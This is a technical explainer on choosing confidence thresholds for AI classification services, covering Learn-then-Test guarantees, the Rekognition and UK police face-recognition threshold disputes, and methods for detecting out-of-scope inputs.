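Before looking at the data, the integrator fixes three things: the highest acceptable risk, say 5%; the acceptable chance of choosing a threshold whose risk exceeds that limit, say 10%; and a list of candidate thresholds. The integrator then runs labelled examples through the service and, for each candidate, counts the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, k.

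Then comes the test. If the true risk at this threshold were exactly 5%, how likely would k or fewer errors be? This probability is the p-value, and the binomial distribution gives it exactly. With no errors, it is simply

p-value = 0.95ⁿ

If the p-value is small, so few errors would be unlikely at a risk of 5% or more, and the integrator can conclude that the risk is below 5%. With a single candidate, "small" means at most 0.10. Since 0.95⁴⁴ is about 0.105 and 0.95⁴⁵ is about 0.099, the integrator needs 45 accepted answers without an error.

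Several candidates need a stricter test, because each gives luck another chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% by the number of candidates. For 50 candidates, each p-value must be at most 0.10/50 = 0.002, which takes 122 accepted answers without an error. Errors raise the requirement further:

| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed, 1 candidate | Accepted answers needed, 50 candidates |
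|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 122 |
| 1 | 77 | 166 |
| 2 | 105 | 204 |

Any candidate threshold that passes is safe to use, and the integrator would normally choose the lowest, which has the highest coverage. If none passes, the program should accept nothing.

These are counts of accepted answers, so the benchmark dataset has to be larger. If a threshold accepts half of all inputs, getting 122 accepted answers requires about 244 labelled examples. Stricter limits require many more accepted answers. For a risk of at most 1%, the numbers in the first row would be 230 and 619.

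Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The integrator tests the candidates from the highest threshold down, requires a p-value of at most 0.10 each time, and stops at the first failure. The integrator can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe candidate passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10% however many candidates follow. However, very high thresholds accept few answers, so the first test may fail for lack of data. Brom and Weigang skip thresholds that accept so few answers that they would fail even if every answer were correct.

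Brom and Weigang tried ignoring the order and taking the lowest threshold that passes anywhere, using a closely related test and no correction. This method accepted more answers on average than Learn-then-Test in 128 of 190 evaluations, which covered different models, tasks, languages and targets. Its failure rate usually stayed within the permitted 5%, but clearly exceeded it in one evaluation, and the result was unclear in six. Learn-then-Test stayed within the limit in all 190, while choosing by observed accuracy alone exceeded it in 147.

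The 90% confidence applies to the choice of threshold. If many integrators followed the procedure, each with a fresh sample, at most one in ten would choose a threshold with a true risk above 5%. This confidence level doesn't mean that any particular answer has a 90% or 95% chance of being right.

The scores don't need to be calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this kind of guarantee holds regardless of how good the model is. With a poor model or uninformative scores, the procedure accepts few answers or none.

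### What the guarantee costs

Rafe and Das applied Learn-then-Test with the settings used above (a 5% limit, 90% confidence and 50 candidates with a Bonferroni correction). The table compares the resulting coverage with the coverage of thresholds chosen on separate data without a guarantee.

| Model and type of score | Intents, no guarantee | Intents, guaranteed | Workflow, no guarantee | Workflow, guaranteed |
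|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.93 | 0.528 | 0.17 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 0.95 | 0.507 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, token probabilities | 0.98 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.253 | 0.41 | 0.163 |
| Kev-9B | 0.61 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

Because almost all of Gemma's token probabilities are close to 1, none of the 50 candidates could separate its doubtful answers from the rest.

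Moving from the looser threshold to the guaranteed one lowered Jev's coverage from 0.93 to 0.528 and its observed risk from 4.9% to 0.9%. For 1,000 requests, the looser threshold leaves 70 for review and results in about 46 errors, while the guaranteed one leaves 472 for review and results in about 5. If one error counts as 20 reviews, the totals are equivalent to about 990 and 570 reviews, so the guaranteed threshold is much better. If one error counts as only 5 reviews, the totals are about 300 and 500, so the looser threshold is better. The two thresholds come out equal when an error counts as about ten reviews. That figure is rough because the 0.9% comes from only three errors.

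The number of requests lost to Learn-then-Test's guarantee also depends on how close the target is to the model's accuracy without a threshold. In Brom and Weigang's easier task, with five intents instead of 150, Jev was right about 95% of the time on Portuguese requests without a threshold. For a target of 95%, a threshold chosen by observed accuracy accepted 993 of 1,000 requests, and one chosen by Learn-then-Test accepted 974. For a target of 99%, they accepted 848 and 338.

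With too few labelled examples, no guarantee is possible. Brom and Weigang required 95% confidence, so a target of 99% accuracy needed at least 299 accepted answers without an error. When they had only 250 labelled requests, Learn-then-Test accepted nothing. Choosing by observed accuracy still produced a threshold, but it missed the target in 50% to 65% of trials.

### Inputs that differ from the labelled examples

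The guarantee assumes that future inputs and the labelled examples come at random from the same source. An application is more likely to break this condition than any other, and small differences between the inputs and the examples can be enough to break it.

Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text and then added ordinary typing mistakes, dropped accents and similar noise. The noise reduced Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average. But in 9 of the 12 conditions with typing mistakes, its thresholds missed a target of 95% far too often, in 13% to 81% of trials, even when they were chosen with Learn-then-Test. A version of Laya trained on the task did worse still. Even on clean requests from another part of the same collection, where its accuracy was one point lower, a threshold guaranteed for 99% missed that target in 30% of trials.

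Language had a larger effect. With thresholds chosen on English requests, Jev met a 95% target in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional varieties. Its calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all 51, so an integrator who checked only calibration would have missed the problem.

The margin above the target decided the outcome. In English, 96.2% of Jev's accepted answers were right, 1.2 points more than required. Jev met the target in every language where it lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy, and missed it wherever it lost 1.2 points or more. An integrator can calculate the same margin for any threshold by subtracting the target from the accuracy of the accepted answers. If the margin is only a point or so, the labelled examples need to include the typing mistakes, languages and kinds of request that real users will send, and the integrator will have to re-check the threshold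 when any of these change.

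## Default thresholds and who is responsible for them

The third premise of the argument for acting on high scores requires the integrator to choose the threshold, but an integrator can instead leave the choice to the provider, whose service applies a default threshold when a request doesn't specify one. In 2018, the default for face searches in Amazon's Rekognition was 80%, so a search that used it returned only faces in the customer's collection with a similarity score of at least 80.

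A program runs without an error if the integrator keeps the default threshold, whereas choosing another value properly takes labelled examples and an estimate of how serious each kind of mistake would be. Some integrators probably also read the default as advice from the company that knows the model best. But the provider picked one number for all its customers, without knowing whether a given customer would sort holiday photographs or look for a murder suspect.

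### Members of Congress and arrest photographs

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, tested Rekognition at its default confidence threshold in July 2018. *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that ACLU staff built a collection of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it with public photographs of all 535 members of Congress. Rekognition matched 28 members, about 1 in 19, with photographs of other people. The test cost $12.33.

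Rekognition compared about 13.4 million pairs of faces, so the 28 false matches were roughly two per million comparisons. At the same rate, searching a million arrest photographs would produce about two false matches for every politician.

Nearly 40% of the false matches involved people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. If every member had been equally likely to get a false match, a result this uneven would have had a probability of about 1.5%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Rekognition may have been worse at telling darker-skinned faces apart, or the collection may have contained more people who resembled those members, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

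### Amazon's reply

Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's work on artificial intelligence, responded in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). He argued that 80% suits many general uses but that police should use at least 99%. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that Amazon repeated the ACLU's test at 99% with about 850,000 faces, more than 30 times as many as the ACLU used, and got no false matches. In January 2019, AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* reported another test with no false matches, which compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million faces.

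These results are good evidence that a higher threshold removes most false matches on photographs of this kind, but they don't establish that the rate is zero. If 535 searches produce no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 180 searches, at 95% confidence.

Neither result included the share of correct matches that the higher threshold would discard. Gizmodo reported on a slide from an Oregon sheriff's office that showed a correct match with a score of 96.03%, which a 99% threshold would have discarded.

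### What Amazon advised and what one police force did

In *About-Face*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, compiled a timeline of Amazon's advice on thresholds. Before the ACLU's test, an Amazon blog post about finding persons of interest, published with a police customer, used a threshold of 85%. After the test, a spokesperson recommended at least 95% for police work, and Wood's post recommended 99%. The ACLU also pointed out that Amazon's website showed 80% in an example called "Face-Based User Verification".

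The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was the only police force that Amazon had acknowledged as a user. A spokesperson for the office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." The system displayed the five most similar faces for every search, however low their scores. Deputies didn't see the scores, according to the Daily Herald.

This was not necessarily careless, because the office treated the five faces as leads and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. Patrick Grother, who ran face-recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defended this kind of use in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, using the example of a shooting suspect who refused to give his name. Investigators with one photograph and plenty of time can set the threshold near zero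 and look through the candidates themselves. They need a high threshold when they have many searches and few people to check the results.

Hiding the scores is harder to defend. An investigator who sees five faces without scores can't tell a near-certain match from the best of five poor ones, and every search returns five faces even if the right person isn't in the collection.

Amazon defended the office's practice by saying that people reviewed every lead. It then published guidelines recommending that police always use a 99% confidence threshold for identification. The case shows that a published recommendation didn't determine how Amazon's best-known police customer used the service, though one office's practice can't show how police in general used it.

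### The case against the user

Amazon's position amounts to an argument that the ACLU, and any police force that copied it, chose the wrong setting:

1. The right threshold depends on the purpose and on the cost of each error.
2. The user knows the purpose, and the provider doesn't.
3. Amazon told police users which threshold to choose.
4. At that threshold, the false matches disappear.
5. So a user who keeps 80% for police work is responsible for the false matches.

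The first premise follows from the cost rule. The second is only partly true here. Amazon may not have known what an individual account was for, but it was marketing Rekognition to police, so it knew some customers would search for suspects. The third is the weakest, because a customer who followed Amazon's example would have used 85%. The evidence supports the fourth only for clear photographs, and the fourth leaves out the matches that police would lose.

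### The case against the provider

The ACLU's reply was that Amazon had admitted its product was "dangerous out of the box". Its argument needs these premises:

1. Some customers will keep the default.
2. The provider can foresee that some of them will use the service to identify suspects.
3. At the default, such searches match innocent people.
4. The provider could have prevented this at little cost.
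5. So the provider is responsible for the false matches.

The second and third premises are well supported. The first is plausible, but Washington County is a poor example of it. The office had no threshold, so a default of 99% would have changed nothing if its software still retrieved the top five faces.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the remedy. A universal default of 99% would make a family photo album miss many pictures of the same child, for little benefit. Asking customers about their purpose, which the ACLU criticised Amazon for not doing, would be more useful. Removing the default for face searches and returning an error when a request has no threshold would also be more useful. Integrators would have to write one more line of code and could no longer overlook the choice, though some would copy 80% from an example.

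Both arguments are therefore partly right. The provider is responsible for a default it can foresee people misusing, and for examples that contradict its advice. The integrator is responsible for the threshold in the finished application, because nobody else knows what happens after a match. The ACLU's wider objection, that governments shouldn't have this kind of surveillance tool, doesn't depend on the threshold, and a more accurate service could strengthen it.

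### Photographs from real investigations

Both tests used politicians' public portraits, which are usually sharp, well lit and taken from the front. Police often have pictures from shop security cameras, which may be dark, blurred or taken from above. Poor pictures tend to lower the score of a correct match, so a 99% threshold could reject many more correct matches than a test on portraits would suggest. It is also unknown how many false matches such pictures would produce.

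Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* reports that an official review found a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs taken in Scotland between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition.

### British police and the Police National Database

A more recent dispute in the UK concerned a threshold that police chiefs had chosen deliberately. British forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

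The tests come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a collection of about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection and 3,914 for people who weren't. The last three columns show how often a search for someone who wasn't in the collection returned at least one face.

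| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The figures for Black women are imprecise because they come from only 60 volunteers, but the difference from white women is far too large to be due to chance. On these photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 seems worthwhile, because it removes more than 90% of the false matches and loses less than 2% of the correct ones.

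UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their facial recognition technology was biased, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

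That fall may mean that the higher threshold removed mostly false matches, as intended. It may instead mean that real police pictures score lower than the laboratory's good-quality photographs, so the forces lost many correct matches too. The two percentages count all results, right or wrong, so they can't show which explanation is correct. Before deciding, the council could have had both thresholds tested on a sample of old searches with known outcomes.

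In December 2025, the Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office said the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's table.

The dispute also exposes a gap in the cost rule, because an integrator that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low. A police force notices the leads it loses when it raises its threshold, but a false match mostly harms someone whose custody photograph happens to resemble a suspect, and that person has no say in the threshold.

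The Home Office's main answer is that a trained operator and an investigator check every match. This review justifies a low threshold only if the reviewers understand what a match means. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, though nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. A year later, the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a few cases. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of that inspection.

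Live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, has a better record. London's Metropolitan Police disclosed that its threshold was at least 0.6 at first and 0.64 from July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The software comes from a different company and has its own scale, so the lower number doesn't mean a laxer standard.

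### What providers now advise

Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition's face comparison in June 2020, at first for a year and then indefinitely, but its published advice still covers police work. In *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence*, AWS recommends a 99% threshold wherever highly accurate matches matter and limits police use to narrowing the field for human judgment, but it leaves the choice of threshold to the customer.

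AWS's service card, *Rekognition face matching*, recommends that customers test the service on their own content for each use. This is better advice than any single number, because testing would reveal both the correct matches that a 99% threshold rejects and the false ones it blocks. Testing is also more work, and the service returns no error if a customer skips it. Google's SafeSearch example likewise covers one use and leaves other customers to work out their own setting.

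### Whether providers should monitor their customers

The provider knows the training data and sees requests from every customer, so it could notice that a certain kind of picture scores badly across customers. The integrator knows the purpose, the consequences of errors and, sometimes, whether a match turned out to be right. Choosing a good threshold takes both kinds of knowledge, but an ordinary request to the service transmits very little of either.

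Providers could narrow the gap by watching for risky use. Each Rekognition request can include a threshold, and Amazon hosts the collection of faces that the customer searches. It could therefore warn any account that searches a large collection at an 80% threshold, and ask what the searches are for. Amazon declined to tell Gizmodo whether it tracked its customers' thresholds. It said that it suspends customers who use its services irresponsibly, but that a police force with a threshold below 99% wasn't using them irresponsibly.

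The objection to monitoring is privacy. To find out what a customer is doing, a provider might have to look at the customer's pictures, which could show suspects, victims or children. The people in the pictures haven't agreed to that, and the customer may have a legal duty to keep the pictures confidential. Monitoring would also give a few large companies a detailed view of their customers' work, including police work.

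A provider that monitors only the threshold, the size of the collection and the number of searches learns little about any individual. These settings are also weak evidence of misuse, since a customer that requests low-scoring faces can apply a stricter threshold in its own program or have a person examine every result. They would justify asking the customer about its use, but would hardly justify suspending its account.

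### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility along similar lines for "high-risk" systems, which include those that identify people remotely by their faces. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level and the intended purpose in its instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It must also make sure that any input data it controls suits the intended purpose.

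The Act sets no confidence threshold, but if a provider's instructions required 99% for police searches, a force that ignored them would breach a legal duty. An integrator that repurposes a general service for a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties. For remote face identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police.

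Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as face identification, the proposed delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. Providers and integrators need to check which date is now in force.

The Act doesn't bind British police in Britain. They have duties under equality and data protection law, and the government announced further rules in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government plans to create an independent watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology, and to require independent tests for bias. A replacement for the Cognitec software is due to be available to forces in 2027.

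Wood suggested in 2018 that governments might specify the confidence levels police must use. A fixed number would work badly because products use different scales. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that Idemia's software, which the Home Office intends for its new national service, made no errors in tests at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. A law that required "0.85" would be meaningless on that scale. A limit on the rate of false matches for each group would carry over between products, provided that the tests used realistic pictures and the threshold that police set. The threshold matters because Cognitec's software would pass a test for unequal false matches at 0.90 and fail it at 0.80.

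## Recognising out-of-scope inputs

The fourth premise of the argument for acting on high scores is that out-of-scope inputs score low, so a single threshold stops both them and doubtful ordinary cases. Out-of-scope inputs often do score lower on average, but whether enough of them fall below the threshold depends on how the integrator chose it. The damage depends on how many out-of-scope inputs arrive.

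### Rejecting inputs with a low top score

The simplest detector needs only the scores that the service already returns. It takes the highest score among the labels for an input x and rejects the input if that score is below a threshold t:

reject x if max score(x) < t

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this rule as a minimum standard for more elaborate methods to beat. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described beating it as nontrivial. The 2016 paper also warned that the top score is misleading on its own, because networks can give high scores to wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. A score of 0.9 is informative only when compared with the scores of other inputs.

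Researchers usually grade such a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of in-scope inputs the detector accepts against the share of out-of-scope inputs it accepts, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen in-scope input scores higher than a randomly chosen out-of-scope one, with ties counting half. This is the same measure as the AUC for right and wrong answers, but here it compares in-scope with out-of-scope inputs.

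Suppose three in-scope requests score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two out-of-scope requests score 0.70 and 0.30. Pairing each in-scope request with each out-of-scope request gives six pairs. The in-scope request scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so a good AUROC shows that the scores rank the inputs well but doesn't show how many out-of-scope inputs a given program will accept.

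### Out-of-scope requests to a virtual assistant

Rafe and Das took the intent requests for their benchmark from CLINC-150, a public collection that also includes requests matching none of its 150 intents. They gave the models 600 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope requests, each with the same 150 options. They then used separate data to choose a threshold for each model that would keep the risk on accepted in-scope requests near 5%.

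| Model and type of score | AUROC | In-scope requests accepted | Out-of-scope requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.921 | 92% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 0.925 | 95% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, token probabilities | 0.932 | 87% | 16.5% |
| Nimble-9B, an open decision model | 0.923 | 66% | 3.0% |
| Kev-9B | 0.933 | 61% | 1.5% |

The AUROCs are almost the same, but Jev accepted about 20 times as many out-of-scope requests as Kev-9B. The difference comes from how the thresholds were chosen. Kev-9B answered only 85% of the in-scope requests correctly, so its threshold had to reject many of them to bring the risk down to 5%, and it rejected nearly all the out-of-scope requests as well. Jev was right on 91.3% and Gemma on 94.2%, so they could meet the same limit while rejecting far fewer requests.

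If a model is accurate, an integrator who looks only at in-scope errors when setting a threshold could end up accepting every out-of-scope request. DeBERTa-v3-large, a conventional classifier trained on labelled examples of the task, separated in-scope from out-of-scope requests with an AUROC of 0.989, the best in the comparison. It was also right on 95.3% of the in-scope requests, so it meets a 5% limit on in-scope errors with no threshold at all. To benefit from how well it separates the two groups, the integrator has to choose a threshold with out-of-scope requests in mind.

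Another remedy is to give the model an option for requests that match nothing else, just as the extra label "document" gave the pet classifier an option for the vaccination record. Rafe and Das added an "out of scope" option to the 150 intents. Jev assigned it to 58.5% of the out-of-scope requests and only 0.3% of the in-scope ones. With a new threshold chosen by the same rule, Jev accepted 19.5% of the out-of-scope requests instead of 31%, and still accepted 92.5% of the in-scope ones.

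The option helped some models much more than others. Qwen's rate of false acceptance, read from its token probabilities, fell from 16.5% to 3.5%. Four of the open decision models chose the option for at most 16.5% of out-of-scope requests, so it barely helped them. Rafe and Das cite another evaluation in which Jev chose such an option for 77.6% of out-of-scope requests, and suggest that different wording or a different mix of requests could explain the gap. An integrator should therefore test the option before relying on it.

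### How the share of out-of-scope requests changes the error rate

If the risk on in-scope requests is 5%, the share of all accepted answers that are wrong will be higher when the assistant also accepts out-of-scope requests. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them out of scope, and uses Jev with the threshold but without the extra option. It accepts 92% of the 900 in-scope requests, or 828, and about 41 of those answers are wrong. It also accepts 31 of the 100 out-of-scope requests, and all 31 answers are wrong because none of the intents fits. In total, about 72 of the 859 accepted answers are wrong, or 8.4%.

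If the model and threshold stay the same but 300 of the 1,000 requests are out of scope, the program accepts 644 in-scope requests, about 32 of them with wrong answers, and 93 out-of-scope ones. About 125 of the 737 accepted answers (17%) are then wrong.

In general, let q be the share of requests that are out of scope, c the coverage of in-scope requests, r the risk among those accepted and a the share of out-of-scope requests accepted. Then:

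overall risk = [r × c × (1 − q) + a × q] / [c × (1 − q) + a × q]

The table applies this formula to three of the policies, with an in-scope risk of 5% for each.

| Policy | In-scope requests rejected | Overall risk, 10% out of scope | Overall risk, 30% out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, threshold only | 8% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Jev, threshold and "out of scope" option | 7.5% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Kev-9B, threshold only | 39% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

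Kev-9B keeps the overall risk near 5% by rejecting 351 of 900 in-scope requests, while Jev rejects 72. Which is better depends on whether a misrouted request or an unnecessary rejection does more harm.

The figures for Jev are imprecise. The 95% interval for its 31% runs from 14.2% to 50.2%, which puts the overall risk between 6.6% and 10.4% when a tenth of requests are out of scope.

The integrator also has to estimate q, usually by labelling a sample of live requests. For the German stop-sign detector, Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating q from records of where the vehicles have been, the pictures they took and how often traffic signs have changed. In their example, the estimate rises over time.

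### What an outside detector can see

Many published detectors use information that cloud services hide. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) sorts methods for detecting language models' hallucinations by whether they need the model's internal state, its token probabilities or only its output. Integrators can't use methods that need internal state with a closed service, and fewer services now support those that need token probabilities. For labelling services, *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) reports that most commercial interfaces return probabilities but often hide the logits, partly to make the model harder to steal.

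Hidden logits rule out the energy score, a well-known alternative to the top softmax score. It adds up the exponentials of the logits and takes the logarithm of the total:

log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

The log-sum-exp of the pet classifier's logits (2.0, 0.5 and 0.1) is about 2.3. If all three logits were lower by 10, it would be about −7.7, which could mean that every label fits badly. Softmax produces the same scores in both cases, so an integrator who receives only the scores can't tell them apart.

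An integrator can still examine the input before sending it, ask another model about it, compare several answers or use facts about the situation.

### Checking the input

Some checks can be written as ordinary code. A program can detect the language of a message before sending it to an English-only service, or reject a photograph that is too dark. Such rules are simple to implement and explain, but they catch only the problems that the programmer anticipated. They can also be poor at finding errors, as the operating-conditions monitor was in the runway test.

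SafeML, a monitoring method, measures the statistical distance between the distribution of the training data and that of a group of recent inputs. An integrator without the training data could use the benchmark dataset instead. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 20% of the benchmark photographs but 55% of this week's uploads fall below a certain brightness, the distance for brightness is at least 0.35.

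This can reveal that the inputs as a whole have changed, but it is weak at finding single out-of-scope inputs. One scanned document among 1,000 photographs shifts the distribution by at most 0.001. SafeML also originally had no rule for how large a distance is too large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) proposes a systematic way to choose this threshold and uses power analysis, a standard statistical method, to work out how many inputs to compare. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still calls the choice of threshold a challenge.

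### A separate scope classifier

A second model can decide whether a request is in scope before the first one answers. Rodrigues and Vas compared candidates for this role in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), using a larger part of CLINC-150 with 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope requests. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on labelled examples that included out-of-scope ones, and it caught 58.1% of the out-of-scope requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% with no training on the task, given only the list of intents and the option to answer that none applied.

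The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage, because Claude also rejected more legitimate requests. The reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 158 of the 4,500 in-scope requests (3.5%) and RoBERTa only about 11 (0.2%). RoBERTa might have caught many more out-of-scope requests if it had been set to flag requests more readily. In Rafe and Das's test, the top score that a similar model, BERT-base, gave each input separated in-scope from out-of-scope inputs with an AUROC of 0.975.

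The false alarms matter most when out-of-scope requests are rare. If only 10 requests in 1,000 are out of scope, Claude would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 35 others, so four in five of its flags would be mistaken.

Claude took a median of 981 milliseconds per request, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests. A second is a long delay in a spoken conversation but hardly matters when sorting email. Claude also adapted when the scope changed. Rodrigues and Vas split the intents between two imaginary applications and trained RoBERTa on the first. RoBERTa got every request to the second wrong because it had no labels for them, while Claude was right about 94% of the time on both after receiving the relevant list of intents. An integrator who often adds or removes functions would have to keep retraining a classifier like RoBERTa.

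### Agreement between answers

An integrator can send the same input to two services, or slightly altered copies to one service, and distrust the answer if the replies differ. SmartGear makes this kind of comparison between related services.

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested a closely related method. They gave a traffic-sign classifier ten successive pictures of each sign, as a camera in an approaching car would see it, with realistic rain, darkness and dirt added. The classifier was wrong on 7.89% of single pictures. Taking a majority vote over the pictures seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth picture. Some of the improvement by the tenth picture came from the sign getting larger in the frame.

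The gain from ten attempts is smaller than one might expect because the errors are correlated. A dirty lens, for example, spoils every picture in the series. If errors were independent, three wrong answers in a row would occur about once in 2,000 cases (0.0789³ ≈ 0.0005). When Groß and colleagues multiplied the error probabilities as if the errors were independent, the combined estimates were badly overconfident.

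Out-of-scope inputs are likely to make this worse. The experiment didn't test them, since all its signs were in scope, but a pet classifier with no label for documents may well call a vaccination record "dog" however one crops or brightens the image. Two services with similar training data can also make the same mistake. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that an input is in scope, though disagreement is still a good reason for suspicion.

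With language models, the integrator can instead ask the same question in several wordings and compare the answers. *As If We've Met Before* (2025) used ten differently worded prompts to test whether GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had seen a text in training, and combined the log-probabilities of its yes/no answers into measures of uncertainty. The method was right at most 68.8% of the time. Even a perfect method would only show whether the model had seen a text in training, not whether the input is in scope. Whisper, for example, was trained on many languages that it transcribes badly.

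### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a model and estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, without looking inside the model. It follows the three layers of the onion shell model: model fit, input quality and scope compliance. Gerber and colleagues describe how it works for a car that recognises traffic signs.

The wrapper collects facts about input quality, such as the reading of a rain sensor. A decision tree uses these facts to sort situations into groups, for example "heavy rain, dark" and "dry, daylight". For each group, the wrapper counts the model's errors on labelled examples and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate at a chosen confidence level. With 200 examples and no errors, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 3.4%. Learn-then-Test uses the same binomial calculation.

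A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the car is outside the model's scope. It might compare the car's GPS position with the borders of Germany, or measure how closely current data resemble the development data. The wrapper then combines the two estimates, cautiously assuming that every out-of-scope use fails. An error limit of 2% and a 1% chance of being out of scope give 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 3%. If the GPS shows that the car is in France, the estimate rises to 100%, even if the picture is clear and the model's own score is high.

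The wrapper's main attraction is this ability to use facts from outside the input. For example, the integrator of a transcription tool knows whether the customer is a hospital. These facts have limits, though. A GPS position can be used to detect a border crossing, but not to find out that Germany has redesigned a sign.

The published tests support the part that deals with input quality. In the traffic-sign experiment, Groß and colleagues' extended wrapper, which also uses earlier pictures of the same sign, could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases, at 99.9% confidence. Combined with majority voting, it reduced the Brier score from 0.0661 to 0.0356 (lower is better). Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied wrappers to models that identify blood cell types and slightly improved the estimates for lymphocytes.

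Both studies left out the scope check because all their data were in scope. The 100 blood donors were healthy, for example, so the study couldn't show whether a wrapper would detect blood changed by disease. A border check works if the position is right and the border is the limit of the scope. How well a wrapper can detect less clear-cut departures from scope remains to be tested.

The decision tree's error estimates can jump at the boundaries between groups. For example, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may fall into one group and one at 15.1 metres into another with a very different error rate. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these jumps, but all five made the estimates harder to interpret and slower to compute.

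### Choosing the detector's threshold

Most detectors return a score, so the integrator needs a threshold for them too. In-scope examples are enough to limit false alarms. If the integrator sets the threshold so that 95% of in-scope examples pass, about 5% of future in-scope inputs should set off the detector. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that balancing false alarms against missed out-of-scope inputs also requires out-of-scope examples.

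*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a formula for the safety margin. If the threshold flags a share q of m independent in-scope examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true false-alarm rate is at most

q + √(log(2/δ) / (2m))

For a 5% target, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit on the false-alarm rate is about 9.3%. With 10,000 examples, it is about 6.4%. The formula doesn't limit misses, so a detector could stay within the false-alarm limit and still let every out-of-scope input through.

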